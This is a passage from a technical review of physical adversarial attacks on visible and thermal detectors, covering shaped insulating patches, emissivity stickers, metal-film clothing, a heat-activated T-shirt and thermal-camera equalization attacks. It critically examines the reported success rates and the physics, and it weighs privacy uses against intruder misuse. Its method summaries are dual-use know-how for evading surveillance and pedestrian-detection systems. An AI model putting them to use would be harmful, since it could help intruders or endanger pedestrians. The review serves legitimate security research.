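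A third thermal attack led to the two-camera patch. In *Physically Adversarial Infrared Patches with Learnable Shapes and Locations* (2023), Xingxing Wei, Jie Yu and Yao Huang used software to choose both the outline and the position of a patch. A vehicle detector missed its target in 696 of 750 video frames (92.8%). Unlike a printed colour or a hidden heat source, an outline can appear in both visible and infrared images.

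### One outline for two cameras

The same group used that idea to make a patch for both cameras. In *Unified Adversarial Patch for Cross-modal Attacks in the Physical World*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023) cut shapes from a white insulating material and attached them to a person's clothes. The material looks white in the visible image and, because it holds back body heat, dark in the thermal one. They varied only the outline of the shapes, not the material's colour or insulation.

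To simulate the patch, the software alters each image $x$ as follows:

$$x^{adv} = x \odot (1 - M) + \hat{x} \odot M$$

$M$ is a mask that equals 1 inside the outline and 0 outside it, $\hat{x}$ is the material's appearance to each camera, and $\odot$ is pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The visible and thermal images have different $\hat{x}$ but share the same $M$, so a person could cut out any shape the search finds.

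The outline is a smooth closed curve through a ring of anchor points. Wei and colleagues' "boundary-limited" search restricts where these points can move so that the curve doesn't cross itself, shrink to slivers or extend beyond the body. Each point must stay within its own wedge of a circle, which keeps the points in order, and must also stay outside a small inner circle and inside a box around the body.

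The search imitates evolution. It starts with 30 candidate shapes, mixes and alters their points to produce new ones, and keeps the better of each old and new pair, for up to 200 rounds. This black-box attack uses only the detectors' confidence scores, but it can require testing about 6,000 shapes for a single pair of images. An outsider could get that many scores from few cars or alarm systems, so in practice the attacker would need a copy of the detector or a similar one.

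What counts as a better shape matters a great deal, because one detector usually gives way sooner than the other. For each camera, Wei and colleagues measure progress as

$$d = \frac{s_{clean} - s_{patch}}{s_{clean} - \tau}$$

where $s_{clean}$ and $s_{patch}$ are the confidence scores without and with the patch, and $\tau$ is the threshold below which the detector reports nobody. At $d = 1$ the score has reached the threshold. The quality of a shape is then

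$$J = e^{\lambda \min(d_{visible},\, d_{thermal})}$$

with $\lambda$ a positive constant. Only the camera with less progress counts.

Suppose both detectors give a pedestrian a score of 0.9 and the threshold is 0.5. One shape lowers the visible score to 0.30 and the thermal score to 0.70, for progress of 1.5 and 0.5. Another lowers both scores to 0.54, for progress of 0.9 each. Adding the two values ranks the first shape higher, 2.0 to 1.8, even though the thermal detector still detects the person. Taking the minimum ranks the second higher, 0.9 to 0.5, because it brings both scores close to the threshold. In the tests, using the minimum raised the joint ASR from 50.83% to 73.33%.

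The exponential is harder to justify. The published algorithm only ranks and compares shapes, and the exponential never changes which of two shapes has the higher value, so $\lambda$ should have no effect. Yet Wei and colleagues report that the ASR dropped sharply when they raised $\lambda$ from 2 to 3. Either their program uses the value in a way the paper doesn't describe, or the results vary considerably from one random search to the next.

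### How well the unified patch worked

The main test was a simulation on 120 image pairs from LLVIP, a public collection of aligned visible and thermal images for low-light research. Wei and colleagues chose pairs in which the detectors recognized the pedestrian with high confidence, so the miss rate without a patch was zero by design. They trained one detector for each camera and counted a success only if both missed the person. The ASR was 73.33% (88 of 120 pairs) against YOLOv3 and 69.17% (83 pairs) against Faster R-CNN, an older type of detector that first proposes regions of the image and then classifies them.

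These rates are high for independent detectors, which are the hardest arrangement to hide from. The thermal camera provided most of the remaining protection. Against YOLOv3, the patch lowered average precision by 99.19% in visible images and 74.31% in thermal images. A system that required both cameras to agree would have missed almost every pedestrian.

The attack's success depended mostly on the patches' outline. When the researchers kept the patches' size and position but used circles, squares, rectangles or triangles, the joint ASR averaged about 5%, with a high of 15% for circles. Small errors in making or attaching the patch also made the attack less effective. Shifting the patch by five pixels in simulation reduced the ASR to 55.00%.

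In the physical tests, a person wore the patches in front of both cameras for about 200 frames per setting. The person escaped both detectors in 73.50% of frames when seen from the front indoors. The rate was 71.00% from farther away, 61.50% when the person sat down and 57.00% outdoors. It fell to 46.50% from 30 degrees to the side, because a flat outline looks narrower from an angle.

These percentages are less precise than they look. Successive frames of one person are nearly identical, so 200 frames amount to far fewer than 200 independent trials. The table of physical results also has no row for the same person without patches. The confidence threshold was a fairly high 0.7, which favours the attack. Even in the setting most favourable to the attack, the detectors found the person in about a quarter of frames. If misses were independent, the chance of missing the person in all ten frames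 in one second of video would be only 5%. In real video, misses come in runs, so the true figure is probably higher, but a guard's alarm triggered by a single detection would still be hard to escape.

*Unified Adversarial Patch for Visible-Infrared Cross-modal Attacks in the Physical World* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2023) extended the study and addressed some of these limits; it appeared in a journal in 2024. Letting the search move the patches as well as reshape them raised the ASR against YOLOv3 to 83.33%. The rates for five other detectors ranged from 67.50% to 80.00%. The figures for Faster R-CNN exactly match those in the conference paper, so they probably come from the earlier version of the attack, in which the search did not move the patches.

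To handle side views, the new version also scores each shape as it would look from the left and right, and again uses the worst result as the shape's score. Wei and colleagues report an average gain of 30% in physical tests at different angles. In simulated tests of defences, smoothing the images lowered the ASR from 73.33% to 64.17%, and adversarial training, which adds attacked images to the training set, lowered it to 50.00%.

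The extended study reports still higher rates for vehicles, from 80.50% to 96.50% of frames. But *Infrared Adversarial Car Stickers* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports that the vehicles were model cars, which lack the warm engine that makes a real car's thermal image uneven. Zhu and colleagues also ran the published code and found that it optimizes a new pattern for each image. This is a serious limitation, since a pedestrian can't cut out a new patch for every frame.

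One fixed version of the patch, tested on a simulated thermal car from varying viewpoints, had an average attack success rate of 32% across seven detectors. Stickers of random shape averaged 30%, and the detectors missed 14% of cars with no sticker. The test covered only the thermal part of the attack, but it suggests that most of the patch's advantage comes from fitting it to a particular image.

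Wei and colleagues say their patch was the first to evade both kinds of detector in the physical world. Zhu and colleagues, in their later work on clothing, give that credit to their own group's combination of small bulbs and printed paper. They also point out that Wei's unified patch was tested only against independent detectors, so the tests don't show whether it would fool networks that merge the images.

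### The same patches in different studies

The unified patch's plain white surface limits how it can fool the visible-light detector. Hu and Shi (2023), in *Two-stage optimized unified adversarial patch for attacking visible-infrared cross-modal detectors*, therefore designed a patch, TOUAP, with a separate layer for each camera: a printed pattern of coloured squares on the front and a cooling layer behind it. The software first finds the outline that works best against the thermal detector, then chooses colours for that outline to fool the visible-light detector.

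On LLVIP, TOUAP hid the target from both YOLOv3 detectors in 98.17% of cases. A single-colour version still achieved 90.00%, so the colours contributed less than the design suggests. In physical tests on vehicles, the attack success rate was 100% for the thermal camera and 87.50% for the visible one. If the thermal detector never found the vehicle, the joint rate must also have been 87.50%. The number of photographs was probably small, because one of the results is 81.80%, which matches nine successes in eleven.

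Three studies tested overlapping sets of patches on LLVIP images with YOLOv3. The table gives their simulated ASRs.

| Patch | Extended unified-patch study (%) | TOUAP study (%) | CDUPatch study (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Hot and cold blocks | 30.83 | 21.79 | – |
| Unified patch | 83.33 | 89.73 | 52.0 |
| TOUAP | – | 98.17 | 38.6 |
| CDUPatch | – | – | 73.2 |

Each study's patch ranks first in that study's own table. TOUAP beats the unified patch in the second column but loses to it in the third. The results differ partly because the first two studies optimize a separate patch for each image, while the third optimizes one patch to work on all images. The targets differ too: the unified-patch study hid pedestrians, and the CDUPatch study hid vehicles. ASRs from different papers are therefore not directly comparable.

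### Colour as the link

Long, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *CDUPatch*, wanted a single printed board that would work on many vehicles. Print can reach the thermal camera after all if the sun heats dark colours more than light ones. The study describes the effect with this formula for the surface temperature:

$$T_{surface} = \left(\frac{\alpha G}{\epsilon \sigma} + T_{air}^4\right)^{1/4}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the share of sunlight that the colour absorbs (about 0.9 for black and 0.2 for white), $G$ is the sun's power per square metre, $\epsilon$ is the emissivity, and $\sigma$ is the Stefan-Boltzmann constant.

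The formula greatly exaggerates the effect. With sunlight of 800 watts per square metre, air at 20 °C and an emissivity of 0.9, it gives 47 °C for white and 110 °C for black. It accounts only for heat lost by radiation, but a real board also loses heat to the air, especially in wind.

The patch does not depend on this formula, however. Long and colleagues printed colour gradients, photographed them with both cameras, and trained a small network to predict the thermal brightness of each colour. An optimizer can then use this network to adjust the printed colours so that they lower both detectors' scores. In the researchers' photographs of real boards, the thermal patterns look much like the predictions. Without the network, the ASR for the thermal half of YOLOv5 fell from 73.8% to 20.7%.

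In simulation, CDUPatch achieved ASRs of 57.5% to 74.6% against YOLOv3, YOLOv5, YOLOv8 and Faster R-CNN on vehicles in four datasets: DroneVehicle, VisDrone, LLVIP and the group's own MSDrone. These rates seem to be averages of the results for the two cameras. On MSDrone, the patch hid vehicles from YOLOv5 in 69.2% of visible cases and 73.8% of thermal ones, and the reported ASR is their mean, 71.5%. The same is true of YOLOv8, where the rates were 63.0% and 67.4% and the reported ASR is 65.2%. Given the two separate rates for YOLOv5, the patch could have hidden anywhere from 43.0% to 69.2% of vehicles from both cameras at once.

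A bigger problem is that the link between colour and temperature depends on daylight. At night $G$ is zero, and the formula gives every colour the temperature of the air. Long and colleagues argue that solar radiation is present in both sunny and cloudy weather, but this doesn't apply after dark. According to Hu and Shi, LLVIP has 24 night scenes and 2 daytime ones. CDUPatch's 73.2% on that dataset thus comes mostly from pasting a sun-warmed pattern into scenes without sun. The result is evidence of weaknesses in the detector, but it can't be used to predict how well a printed board would work in those places.

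In the physical tests, drones photographed real cars carrying the printed boards. Long and colleagues describe these tests as qualitative. They list the ranges of distance, angle and patch size over which the attack worked, but not how often it worked within them. In one comparison captioned as real-world, they report success rates of 71.5% for the visible camera and 75.6% for the thermal one, against at most 10.9% for single-colour boards. They do not give the number of trials for this comparison, and the 71.5% is identical to the simulated headline figure for MSDrone.

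### Emissivity as the link

A temperature pattern changes with sun, wind and time of day, but emissivity is a property of the material, so Huang and colleagues based MEC-Patch on emissivity. The patch resembles a dartboard with fields made of different industrial materials, each with a known colour and emissivity. An evolutionary search chooses the position, the outline and the material of each field. It trades off how well the patch fools the detectors, how well it blends in with the background and how small it is. As the search proceeds, it gives more weight to scenes in which the detector is still confident.

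An earlier patch shows how easily a design of this kind can fail. In 2022 Taeho Kim, Hyo Jin Lee and Yong Man Ro placed sandpaper, steel and aluminium behind a printed poster. Hu and Shi note that the poster made the thermal pattern fainter. This is expected because a thermal camera records radiation from the outermost surface, which was paper.

MEC-Patch uses coloured materials instead of the poster, but colour and emissivity are not fully independent even in its material table. The text describes dark-coated aluminium that keeps an emissivity of 0.15 to 0.25, whereas the black aluminium finishes in the table are listed at 0.55 and 0.82.

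All the results come from simulated patches on vehicles. Across five detectors, the attack success rates (ASRs) ranged from 64.1% to 81.7% on DroneVehicle, 69.0% to 77.2% on VisDrone and 72.2% to 86.1% on LLVIP. In a harder test with simulated snow, desert and night-time city scenes, MEC-Patch achieved 53.5% to 59.0% and the unified patch 15.2% to 21.4%. Changing the detector also weakened the attack, with a patch optimized against YOLOv8 falling from an ASR of 81.7% on that detector to 36.3% on the newer YOLOv11.

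The headline rates are again hard to interpret. A separate table gives ASRs against YOLOv5 of 64.2% in the visible band and 76.8% in the thermal band, so at most 64.2% of vehicles could have escaped detection in both. Yet the headline rates for YOLOv5 are at least 72.0% on every dataset. They must either use a looser criterion than a miss by both cameras or come from different settings. The rows for competing patches are identical to those in the CDUPatch study, so Huang and colleagues appear to have copied them instead of running the attacks again.

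### Does the contrast survive a change in temperature?

The argument for MEC-Patch is that when two materials have the same temperature, the ratio of their emitted radiation equals the ratio of their emissivities. Warmer or colder air changes both materials' emissions by the same factor, so the pattern stays. Huang and colleagues claim stable contrast from −20 °C to 50 °C.

This is correct for emitted radiation, but an opaque surface also reflects a share $1 - \epsilon$ of the heat radiation that reaches it. If the surface has temperature $T$ and its surroundings have temperature $T_s$, the total leaving each square metre is

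$$J = \epsilon \sigma T^4 + (1 - \epsilon)\,\sigma T_s^4$$

For two materials side by side at the same temperature, the difference is

$$J_1 - J_2 = (\epsilon_1 - \epsilon_2)\,\sigma\,(T^4 - T_s^4)$$

The contrast thus depends on how much warmer or colder the patch is than whatever it reflects. The table shows this for the ceramic (emissivity 0.90) and the polished aluminium (emissivity 0.15), both at 300 kelvin (27 °C).

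| What the patch reflects | Ceramic minus aluminium (watts per square metre) |
|---|---:|
| Nothing, as in MEC-Patch's model | 344 |
| A clear sky equivalent to 250 kelvin | 178 |
| Surroundings at 290 kelvin | 44 |
| Surroundings at 300 kelvin | 0 |
| A sun-warmed wall at 310 kelvin | −48 |

The real contrast can be half the modelled value, an eighth of it, or zero. Next to a warm wall it reverses, and the "cold" fields become the bright ones. These figures cover all wavelengths. Limiting them to a camera's own band would change their size, but the contrast would still be zero or reversed in the same cases.

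The aluminium reflects far more than it emits, even when the patch is warmer than its surroundings, contrary to Huang and colleagues' assumption that emission dominates. At 300 kelvin in surroundings at 290 kelvin, it emits 69 watts per square metre and reflects 341. Emission would exceed reflection only if the surroundings were colder than about −79 °C. Reflection falls as emissivity rises, and this weakens or cancels the contrast rather than preserving it, as Huang and colleagues argue it does.

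The assumption of a common temperature is also doubtful. MEC-Patch's fields have different colours, and CDUPatch works because differently coloured surfaces warm up differently in the sun. A dark field might become several degrees warmer than a pale one beside it, and the resulting pattern would change with the weather, which MEC-Patch was supposed to avoid. More simulation of the same kind cannot resolve this, because the program that draws the thermal images uses the formula that omits reflection. Photographs of one patch under clear sky, under cloud and beside a warm wall would be a direct test.

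Emissivity patterns can work on real vehicles. Zhu, Liu and colleagues put thin aluminium stickers on one of two real cars and photographed both from many angles and in several scenes. The thermal detector, a Faster R-CNN, missed the car with optimized stickers in 91.49% of cases, compared with 6.21% for randomly shaped stickers and 0.66% for no stickers. This is the most convincing physical result among these attacks because the detector rarely missed the car in the two comparison conditions. A car with its engine running is warmer than the street in places, which adds to the contrast. However, Zhu and colleagues designed the stickers only as a thermal attack and did not optimize their appearance to a visible camera.

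## Clothing tested against four ways of combining the cameras

The unified patch was tested against two independent detectors, and two earlier designs from South Korea were tested against a mid-fusion network. None of those tests shows whether an attack that works on one arrangement also works on the others. At CVPR 2026, a leading computer-vision conference, Zhu and colleagues presented tests of one attack idea, an outfit of printed fabric and metal film, against early, mid and late fusion and against independent detectors. They tested it first in simulation and then with five volunteers.

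### Side by side, then in layers

The first of the Korean designs is MAP (Multispectral Adversarial Patch), the 2022 patch of metals and sandpaper by Kim, Lee and Ro. The survey *Physical Adversarial Attacks for Surveillance* (2023) reports that they recorded each material's colour and thermal brightness. Their software could then convert a thermal pattern into the matching visible one, and vice versa.

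*Multispectral Invisible Coating* (Kim, Yu and Ro, 2023) describes MAP as a printed patch next to a thermal one. Hu and Shi describe it as a poster laid over the materials. The first description is probably right, because two of its three authors worked on MAP. Placing the patches side by side doubles the size, and the metal makes the result cumbersome.

The 2023 design, MIC, combines the two halves in one piece, with a transparent low-emissivity film over a printed pattern. The thermal camera records the film, and the visible camera records the print through it. The researchers tested MIC on the uncertainty-guided detector that did very badly on people without body heat. The table gives average precision in percent, so a lower score means a stronger attack.

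| Attack | Surveillance scenes | Driving scenes |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 94.4 | 76.3 |
| Visible pattern only | 83.2 | 68.9 |
| Thermal pattern only | 80.9 | 64.7 |
| MAP, same size as MIC | 63.8 | 56.3 |
| MAP, four times the area | 15.3 | 25.1 |
| MIC | 12.1 | 19.5 |

Attacking one camera lowered the detector's score by only 7 to 14 points, whereas in the firefighter results, missing heat alone was enough to hide a person. This is probably because protective gear blocks the heat from nearly the whole body, while a patch leaves most of the body's heat visible.

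Layering the film over the print dims the printed colours, because the film lets through only about 70% of visible light. Light passes through the film twice, once to reach the print and again to reach the camera, so about 49% (0.7 × 0.7) should remain. That is a larger loss than the 30% reduction Zhu and colleagues describe. The film also has a metallic tint, which further changes the colours that the optimizer chose.

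### Fabric in one place, metal in another

Each small square of Zhu and colleagues' outfit is either printed fabric or metal film. Nothing covers the print, so its colours reach the visible camera at full strength. The metal squares look cool to the thermal camera, and the fabric squares show the wearer's warmth.

If its designers describe it correctly, MAP also kept the print and the metal apart. The clothing is new in mixing them square by square over a shirt and trousers, so both patterns are visible from every side. This makes the thermal pattern coarser, with only two brightness levels, one for fabric and one for film. In MIC's tests, a two-level thermal pattern lowered average precision by 59.2 points, compared with 82.3 for three levels and 87.0 for ten.

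For square $i$, the software describes the outfit's appearance to both cameras as

$$X_i = p_i\,(r_i, g_i, b_i, t_{body}) + (1 - p_i)\,(r_f, g_f, b_f, t_{film})$$

where $r_i$, $g_i$ and $b_i$ are the printed colours, $r_f$, $g_f$ and $b_f$ are the fixed colours of the film, and $t_{body}$ and $t_{film}$ are the two thermal brightnesses. The choice of material is $p_i$, which is 1 for fabric and 0 for film.

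This mixture is awkward to optimize. The usual method calculates how a slight increase in each number would change the detector's score, then moves every number a small step in the direction that helps. Colours can change gradually like this, but each square is either metallic or not. A common workaround lets $p_i$ take any value from 0 to 1 during the search and rounds it at the end.

Suppose a square ends the search at $p_i = 0.6$, with a printed red value of 200, a film red value of 150, and thermal brightnesses of 100 for fabric and 40 for film. The software simulates this square with a red value of 180 and a thermal brightness of 76. Rounding turns it into plain fabric, with values of 200 and 100, but the optimizer has tuned the rest of the outfit to work with the blended values, which neither material has.

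Zhu and colleagues round the materials during the search instead. In each step, the software picks about 70% of the squares at random, rounds their material to fabric or film, and adjusts only their colours. In the other squares, it adjusts only $p_i$. The selection changes at every step, so each square gets both kinds of adjustment, and most colours are tuned for materials that a tailor could use.

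Without this random rounding, the simulated ASR was between 46.4% and 88.4%, depending on the detector. With it, the ASR was at least 98.8% for every detector. A simpler existing method, which rounds when it simulates the outfit but ignores the rounding when it calculates the next step, achieved most of this gain, with an ASR of 86.8% to 96.8%.

### The older patches, tested again

For the simulation, Zhu and colleagues dressed a 3D model of a person in the pattern, rendered it from all sides, and pasted it into 500 street scenes from the FLIR dataset. The detectors missed at most 0.4% of people in plain clothing. They missed 4.2% to 37.2% with MAP, 4.0% to 26.2% with MIC, and 2.8% to 27.8% with the unified patch.

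Despite these low scores, the older designs may still work under the conditions they were made for. Zhu and colleagues applied them as the original papers and code describe, so they may not have re-optimized the patterns for the new detectors. If so, the comparison is between a white-box attack and transferred ones. The average also includes views from behind, where a patch on the chest is not visible.

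The random pattern, a control that was not optimized, hid the simulated person from the early-fusion detector in 15.6% of cases and from the mid-fusion detector in 12.0%. MIC did only 11 to 12 percentage points better on those two detectors.

### Five volunteers, 116 videos

In the physical trial, the volunteers appeared in groups of two to four, wearing the adversarial outfit, a random-pattern outfit or ordinary clothes, or holding a unified patch. Zhu and colleagues left out MAP and MIC because they didn't have the special materials these methods need. They filmed with a phone and a thermal camera at the same time, indoors and outdoors, from morning to nightfall and from every direction. The 116 videos average 45 seconds each, and sampling one frame per second gave 5,220 image pairs.

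The first four columns of results are the reported ASRs in percent. The last two exclude people the detector would have missed anyway.

| Detector | Ordinary clothes | Random pattern | Unified patch | Adversarial outfit | Unified patch, corrected | Adversarial outfit, corrected |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Early fusion | 15.2 | 15.6 | 33.4 | 73.5 | 21.5 | 68.8 |
| Mid fusion | 19.6 | 21.5 | 33.3 | 76.5 | 17.0 | 70.8 |
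| Late fusion | 15.3 | 15.3 | 27.6 | 79.2 | 14.5 | 75.4 |
| Visible only | 9.4 | 8.8 | 21.0 | 61.2 | 12.8 | 57.2 |
| Thermal only | 11.6 | 9.7 | 22.2 | 64.4 | 12.0 | 59.7 |

With $a$ for the reported ASR and $c$ for the clean miss rate, the correction is

$$\frac{a - c}{100 - c}$$

For early fusion, this gives (73.5 − 15.2) / (100 − 15.2), or about 69%, meaning the outfit hid about 69 of every 100 people whom the detector would have found in ordinary clothes. The formula assumes that the outfit never makes a person easier to detect, which is reasonable here.

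The correction takes only 4 to 6 points off the outfit's scores, so most of the effect is real. The random-pattern outfit supports this, because it did no better than ordinary clothes on three of the five detectors and at most 2 points better on the other two. The metal squares evidently need the optimized arrangement to hide the wearer.

The unified patch loses proportionally more, and viewing angle may explain much of its low score. According to Zhu and colleagues, it works only within about 30 degrees of straight ahead, which is a sixth of a full circle. If the camera angles were evenly spread, a patch that worked perfectly in that range and nowhere else would have a corrected score of about 17%, and the measured scores run from 12.0% to 21.5%. The outfit's advantage may therefore come largely from covering the whole body.

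In simulation, the detectors missed almost no one in ordinary clothes, but on real video they missed 9% to 20% of such people. The fused detectors did worse than either single-camera detector, although adding a camera should reduce misses. Fusion may not be the cause, because the detectors also differ in age and design. Poor registration between the phone and the thermal camera is another possible cause.

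The outfit also did worse in reality than in simulation, where it almost never failed. One likely reason is that the simulation gives the metal film a single measured thermal brightness. A low-emissivity film mostly reflects heat from its surroundings, so its brightness changes when the wearer walks from a cool corridor into a sunny street.

### How often both independent detectors fail

If a site uses independent detectors and raises an alarm when either one finds a person, the wearer escapes only if both miss. The two single-camera rates, which seem to favor the attacker, do not show how often that happened.

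If the visible detector misses 61.2% of images and the thermal detector misses 64.4%, at least 25.6% of images must be missed by both, because the two rates add up to 125.6%. The share missed by both is at most 61.2%, which happens if the thermal detector misses every image the visible one misses. If the failures are independent, the rate is 0.612 × 0.644, or 39%. The true rate is probably higher, because awkward views and small, distant figures make detection harder for both cameras.

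Even the worst case is below the 73.5% that the outfit achieved against early fusion, the fused detector that resisted it best. This result favours independent detectors with an "either camera" rule, although their networks were newer than the fused ones, which may explain the difference. If the site required both cameras to agree, the advantage would disappear. The wearer would then escape in at least 64.4% of images, and in 86% if the two cameras' failures were independent.

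Zhu and colleagues appear to have counted joint misses in simulation, because their transfer results give a single figure of 98.4% for the pair of detectors. That figure fits the separate rates of 98.8% and 99.4%, which allow a joint rate of only 98.2% to 98.8%. The same count for the real videos would be the most useful number missing from the study.

### One outfit, several detectors

An attacker may not know which type of fusion a system uses, so Zhu and colleagues tested patterns optimized against one detector on others. The table gives simulated ASRs in percent. The last column covers four detectors that were not used to optimize any of the patterns: one early-fusion, one mid-fusion and one late-fusion detector, and an independent pair.

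| Optimized against | Early | Mid | Late | Independent | Four unseen detectors |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Early fusion | 100.0 | 99.0 | 11.2 | 1.0 | 48.6–96.2 |
| Mid fusion | 81.8 | 100.0 | 39.0 | 0.4 | 64.4–92.4 |
| Late fusion | 92.8 | 94.6 | 99.8 | 0.8 | 71.2–97.0 |
| Independent detectors | 61.0 | 86.4 | 38.2 | 98.4 | 42.0–87.0 |
| All four together | 99.8 | 100.0 | 99.4 | 96.2 | 76.4–99.0 |

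Patterns made for early fusion also work well against mid fusion, and vice versa, but both work poorly against late fusion. The pattern made for late fusion transfers better to the other two, perhaps because it has to weaken two complete detectors and cannot exploit the way one network mixes its inputs.

The choice of network mattered at least as much as the choice to keep the cameras separate. None of the three patterns made for fused detectors fooled the independent pair more than 1% of the time. With the same patterns, the unseen independent pair, which uses a different kind of network, missed the person in 48.6% to 91.8% of cases.

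The bottom row shows an ensemble pattern, optimized against all four arrangements at once. Its results of 96.2% to 100.0% on those four are white-box, since the optimizer used them all. On unseen detectors, it beat the best single-detector pattern by 5 points on mid fusion and 7 points on the independent pair, and performed about the same on the other two. Its main benefit is that the attacker doesn't have to guess which arrangement the target uses.

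The unseen early- and late-fusion detectors missed the person at least 78.6% of the time with every pattern the researchers used. These high rates are hard to interpret as successful transfer, because the detectors may be easy to fool with any unusual clothing, and the study reports control results for plain and random patterns only for the original detectors.

### Eight defences and the adaptive test

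Zhu and colleagues also tested eight defences. Four of them smooth, compress, simplify or mask the image before detection, and a fifth is adversarial training. The other three, PAD, NAPGuard and Jedi, search for suspicious regions and suppress them. The outfit still had an ASR of at least 70% against each defence.

The paper does not mention an adaptive attack, so the outfit seems to have been tested without being redesigned to beat the defences. This omission is less serious for an attack that succeeds than for a defence that appears to work, because tuning the outfit to a particular defence would probably make the attack more effective. A more important gap is that the paper does not show whether stronger defences would have stopped it.

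Newer forms of adversarial training may defend better against adversarial clothing than the original method. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), three of whom also worked on the visible-thermal outfit, tested visible-light clothing on real people in *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods*. Clothes optimized against an undefended detector had an attack success rate of 96.09% on that detector but only 5.47% on an adversarially trained one. Zhang and colleagues used a recent form of training designed for object detectors, whereas Zhu and colleagues cite the original method from 2014.

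The protection failed against an adaptive attack. When Zhang and colleagues optimized new clothes against the trained detector, the ASR rose from 5.47% to 76.56%. Those clothes were less effective against other detectors, including the undefended one, where the ASR was 67.97%. They then optimized one outfit against three versions of the detector together. Its ASR was at least 64.84% against each of the nine defences they tried, only two of which had been included in the optimization.

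Defences that find and erase a patch may erase the person too when the pattern is on clothing that covers the body. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared eleven patch defences, though not on clothing, and found a similar problem with one of them, PAD, which tended to mistake people for patches in real photographs. PAD held up relatively well against adaptive attacks, but it needed about half a minute per image, far too long for a car.

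Better training remains the more promising approach. *PBCAT* (2025) reports a 29.7% improvement in detection accuracy over earlier defences under one clothing-style attack. It was not among the eight defences Zhu and colleagues tested, and a visible-thermal version would need its own adaptive test.

### A T-shirt with a hidden pattern

A guard would notice an outfit of bright print and metal squares, even if it fooled a detector. *Thermally Activated Dual-Modal Adversarial Clothing against AI Surveillance Systems* (Long, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a garment that looks like a plain black T-shirt until the wearer switches it on. The group, which also made CDUPatch, presented the garment at the same conference.

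A heating layer warms a dark dye on the shirt's surface until the dye turns transparent and reveals a printed pattern. The heated areas also form an optimized shape in the thermal image. One switch therefore activates both the visible and thermal parts of the attack in less than a minute, and the shirt turns black again as it cools.

Long and colleagues calculate ASR as the drop in detected people divided by the number detected without the pattern. Like the table of Zhu and colleagues' results, this excludes people the detector misses even without the pattern. In simulation, the visible pattern had ASRs of 38.4% to 54.4% on INRIA, a standard set of pedestrian photographs. The thermal pattern reached 80.2% to 88.6% on LLVIP.

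Long and colleagues claim a success rate above 80% in real surveillance settings, but this figure deserves caution because they present their scenes in rooms, lifts, shopping centres and streets as qualitative examples. They also report that the visible pattern worked much better in reality than in simulation, which is surprising and the reverse of what happened with Zhu and colleagues' outfit. The shirt worked at viewing angles up to 35 degrees. At longer range, the visible pattern became too small and blurred to work, but the thermal one remained effective. The researchers used a separate detector for each camera, so the results do not show how well the shirt would work against a fused network.

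### Privacy for the wearer, or cover for an intruder

Long and colleagues present the shirt as protection from surveillance. They cite an index that found AI surveillance in about 78 countries, and argue that people often have no say in how these systems collect and use data about their faces and movements. Detecting people is usually the first step in such a system, so a person the detector misses may also escape the software that would identify or follow them. A pattern that the wearer can turn off suits this purpose because few people want to wear conspicuous clothes all day.

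Albert, Delano and colleagues (2020), in *Ethical Testing in the Real World*, sympathize with this argument. They note that governments already use such systems to track dissidents and identify protesters, and they consider individual agency more important than state security concerns. But they worry that the clothes may not work. In seven earlier studies of patches, clothing, hats and glasses, no team reported more than ten test subjects, and some had only one. Several of the researchers had heard from activists who wanted to use such techniques in dangerous situations.

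The case against is that criminals could use these attacks. Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019), in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, warned that intruders could hold a printed board in front of themselves to get past a camera, and Kim and colleagues give the example of a bank robber in adversarial clothing. Albert and colleagues accept that better attacks would "work both ways". Militaries are also interested. South Korean defence agencies funded MIC, and several of the heated shirt's designers work at the Chinese Academy of Military Science, whose foundation supported the research.

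Current success rates are more useful to an intruder than to a protester. An intruder may need to pass only one camera for a few seconds, and can sometimes find out in advance which detector it uses. A protester may pass dozens of unknown cameras from every angle, and one clear detection can be enough to start tracking. *Physically Realistic Sequence-Level Adversarial Clothing* (2025) therefore argues that clothing has to work across whole video sequences, not isolated frames. The police could also watch the recordings later or run a better detector on them.

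The clothing also creates a traffic risk for its wearer, which an intruder can mostly ignore. Street cameras and cars may use similar person detectors, and Zhu and colleagues used an ensemble to show that one pattern can fool several types. Someone who wears the clothing home to avoid surveillance may also be harder for an automatic braking system to detect at a dark crossing. A switch reduces that risk only if the wearer remembers to use it before stepping into the road.

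## Heat sources that mislead the thermal camera's own image processing

A hot object at the roadside can hide a pedestrian in ordinary clothes by disrupting the software that turns a thermal camera's raw measurements into a picture, whereas adversarial clothing hides only its wearer. Bhupathiraju and colleagues showed this in *The Heat is On*, presented at the computer-security conference NDSS in February 2026. Their attacker never touches the camera or the vehicle and needs no knowledge of the detector. The heat source gives off no visible light, so people nearby cannot see it working and the visible image stays the same.

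The attacks exploited equalization, which compresses the range of brightness; calibration, which corrects the drift of individual pixels; and the lens, which can reflect heat onto the wrong part of the sensor. Disturbing equalization hides real people, while the other two attacks make people appear who are not there.

### Fitting 16,384 levels into 256

Automotive thermal cameras usually measure each pixel with 14 or 16 bits, which allows 16,384 or 65,536 values. Most detectors take 8-bit images, which have 256 levels, because developers train them on ordinary photographs before fine-tuning them on thermal ones. Converting the camera's output to 8 bits therefore requires choosing which differences in heat to keep, a step called equalization or automatic gain control.

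The simplest method is linear. It sets the coldest pixel to 0 and the hottest to 255, and spaces everything else in proportion:

$$I_{out} = 255 \times \frac{I - I_{min}}{I_{max} - I_{min}}$$

A single very hot object raises $I_{max}$, which compresses the rest of the scene into the few lowest levels. The camera maker FLIR's *Basic AGC for Radiometric Lepton images*, a tutorial for developers, illustrates this problem with a firefighter looking for someone in a burning room. The person is at 37 °C, the walls at 30 °C and the fire at about 1,000 °C. The 7-degree difference between the person and the walls is 0.7% of the range, or less than two of the 256 levels.

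Better cameras use plateau equalization, which accounts for how many pixels have each value. *AGC Control*, a page from a FLIR manual on ManualsLib, describes the goal as an equal number of pixels at each of the 256 output levels. Common values therefore get more of the grey scale. The software caps each value's pixel count at a "plateau limit" before assigning the levels, so that a large wall or road doesn't take up nearly all of the scale.

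The following histogram is invented. The image has 10,000 pixels, and the plateau limit is 500. When the hot object is present, it covers 50 pixels that otherwise show trees.

| Object | Pixels | Raw value | Linear, no hot object | Linear, hot object | Plateau, no hot object | Plateau, hot object |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Trees | 4,000 | 3,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
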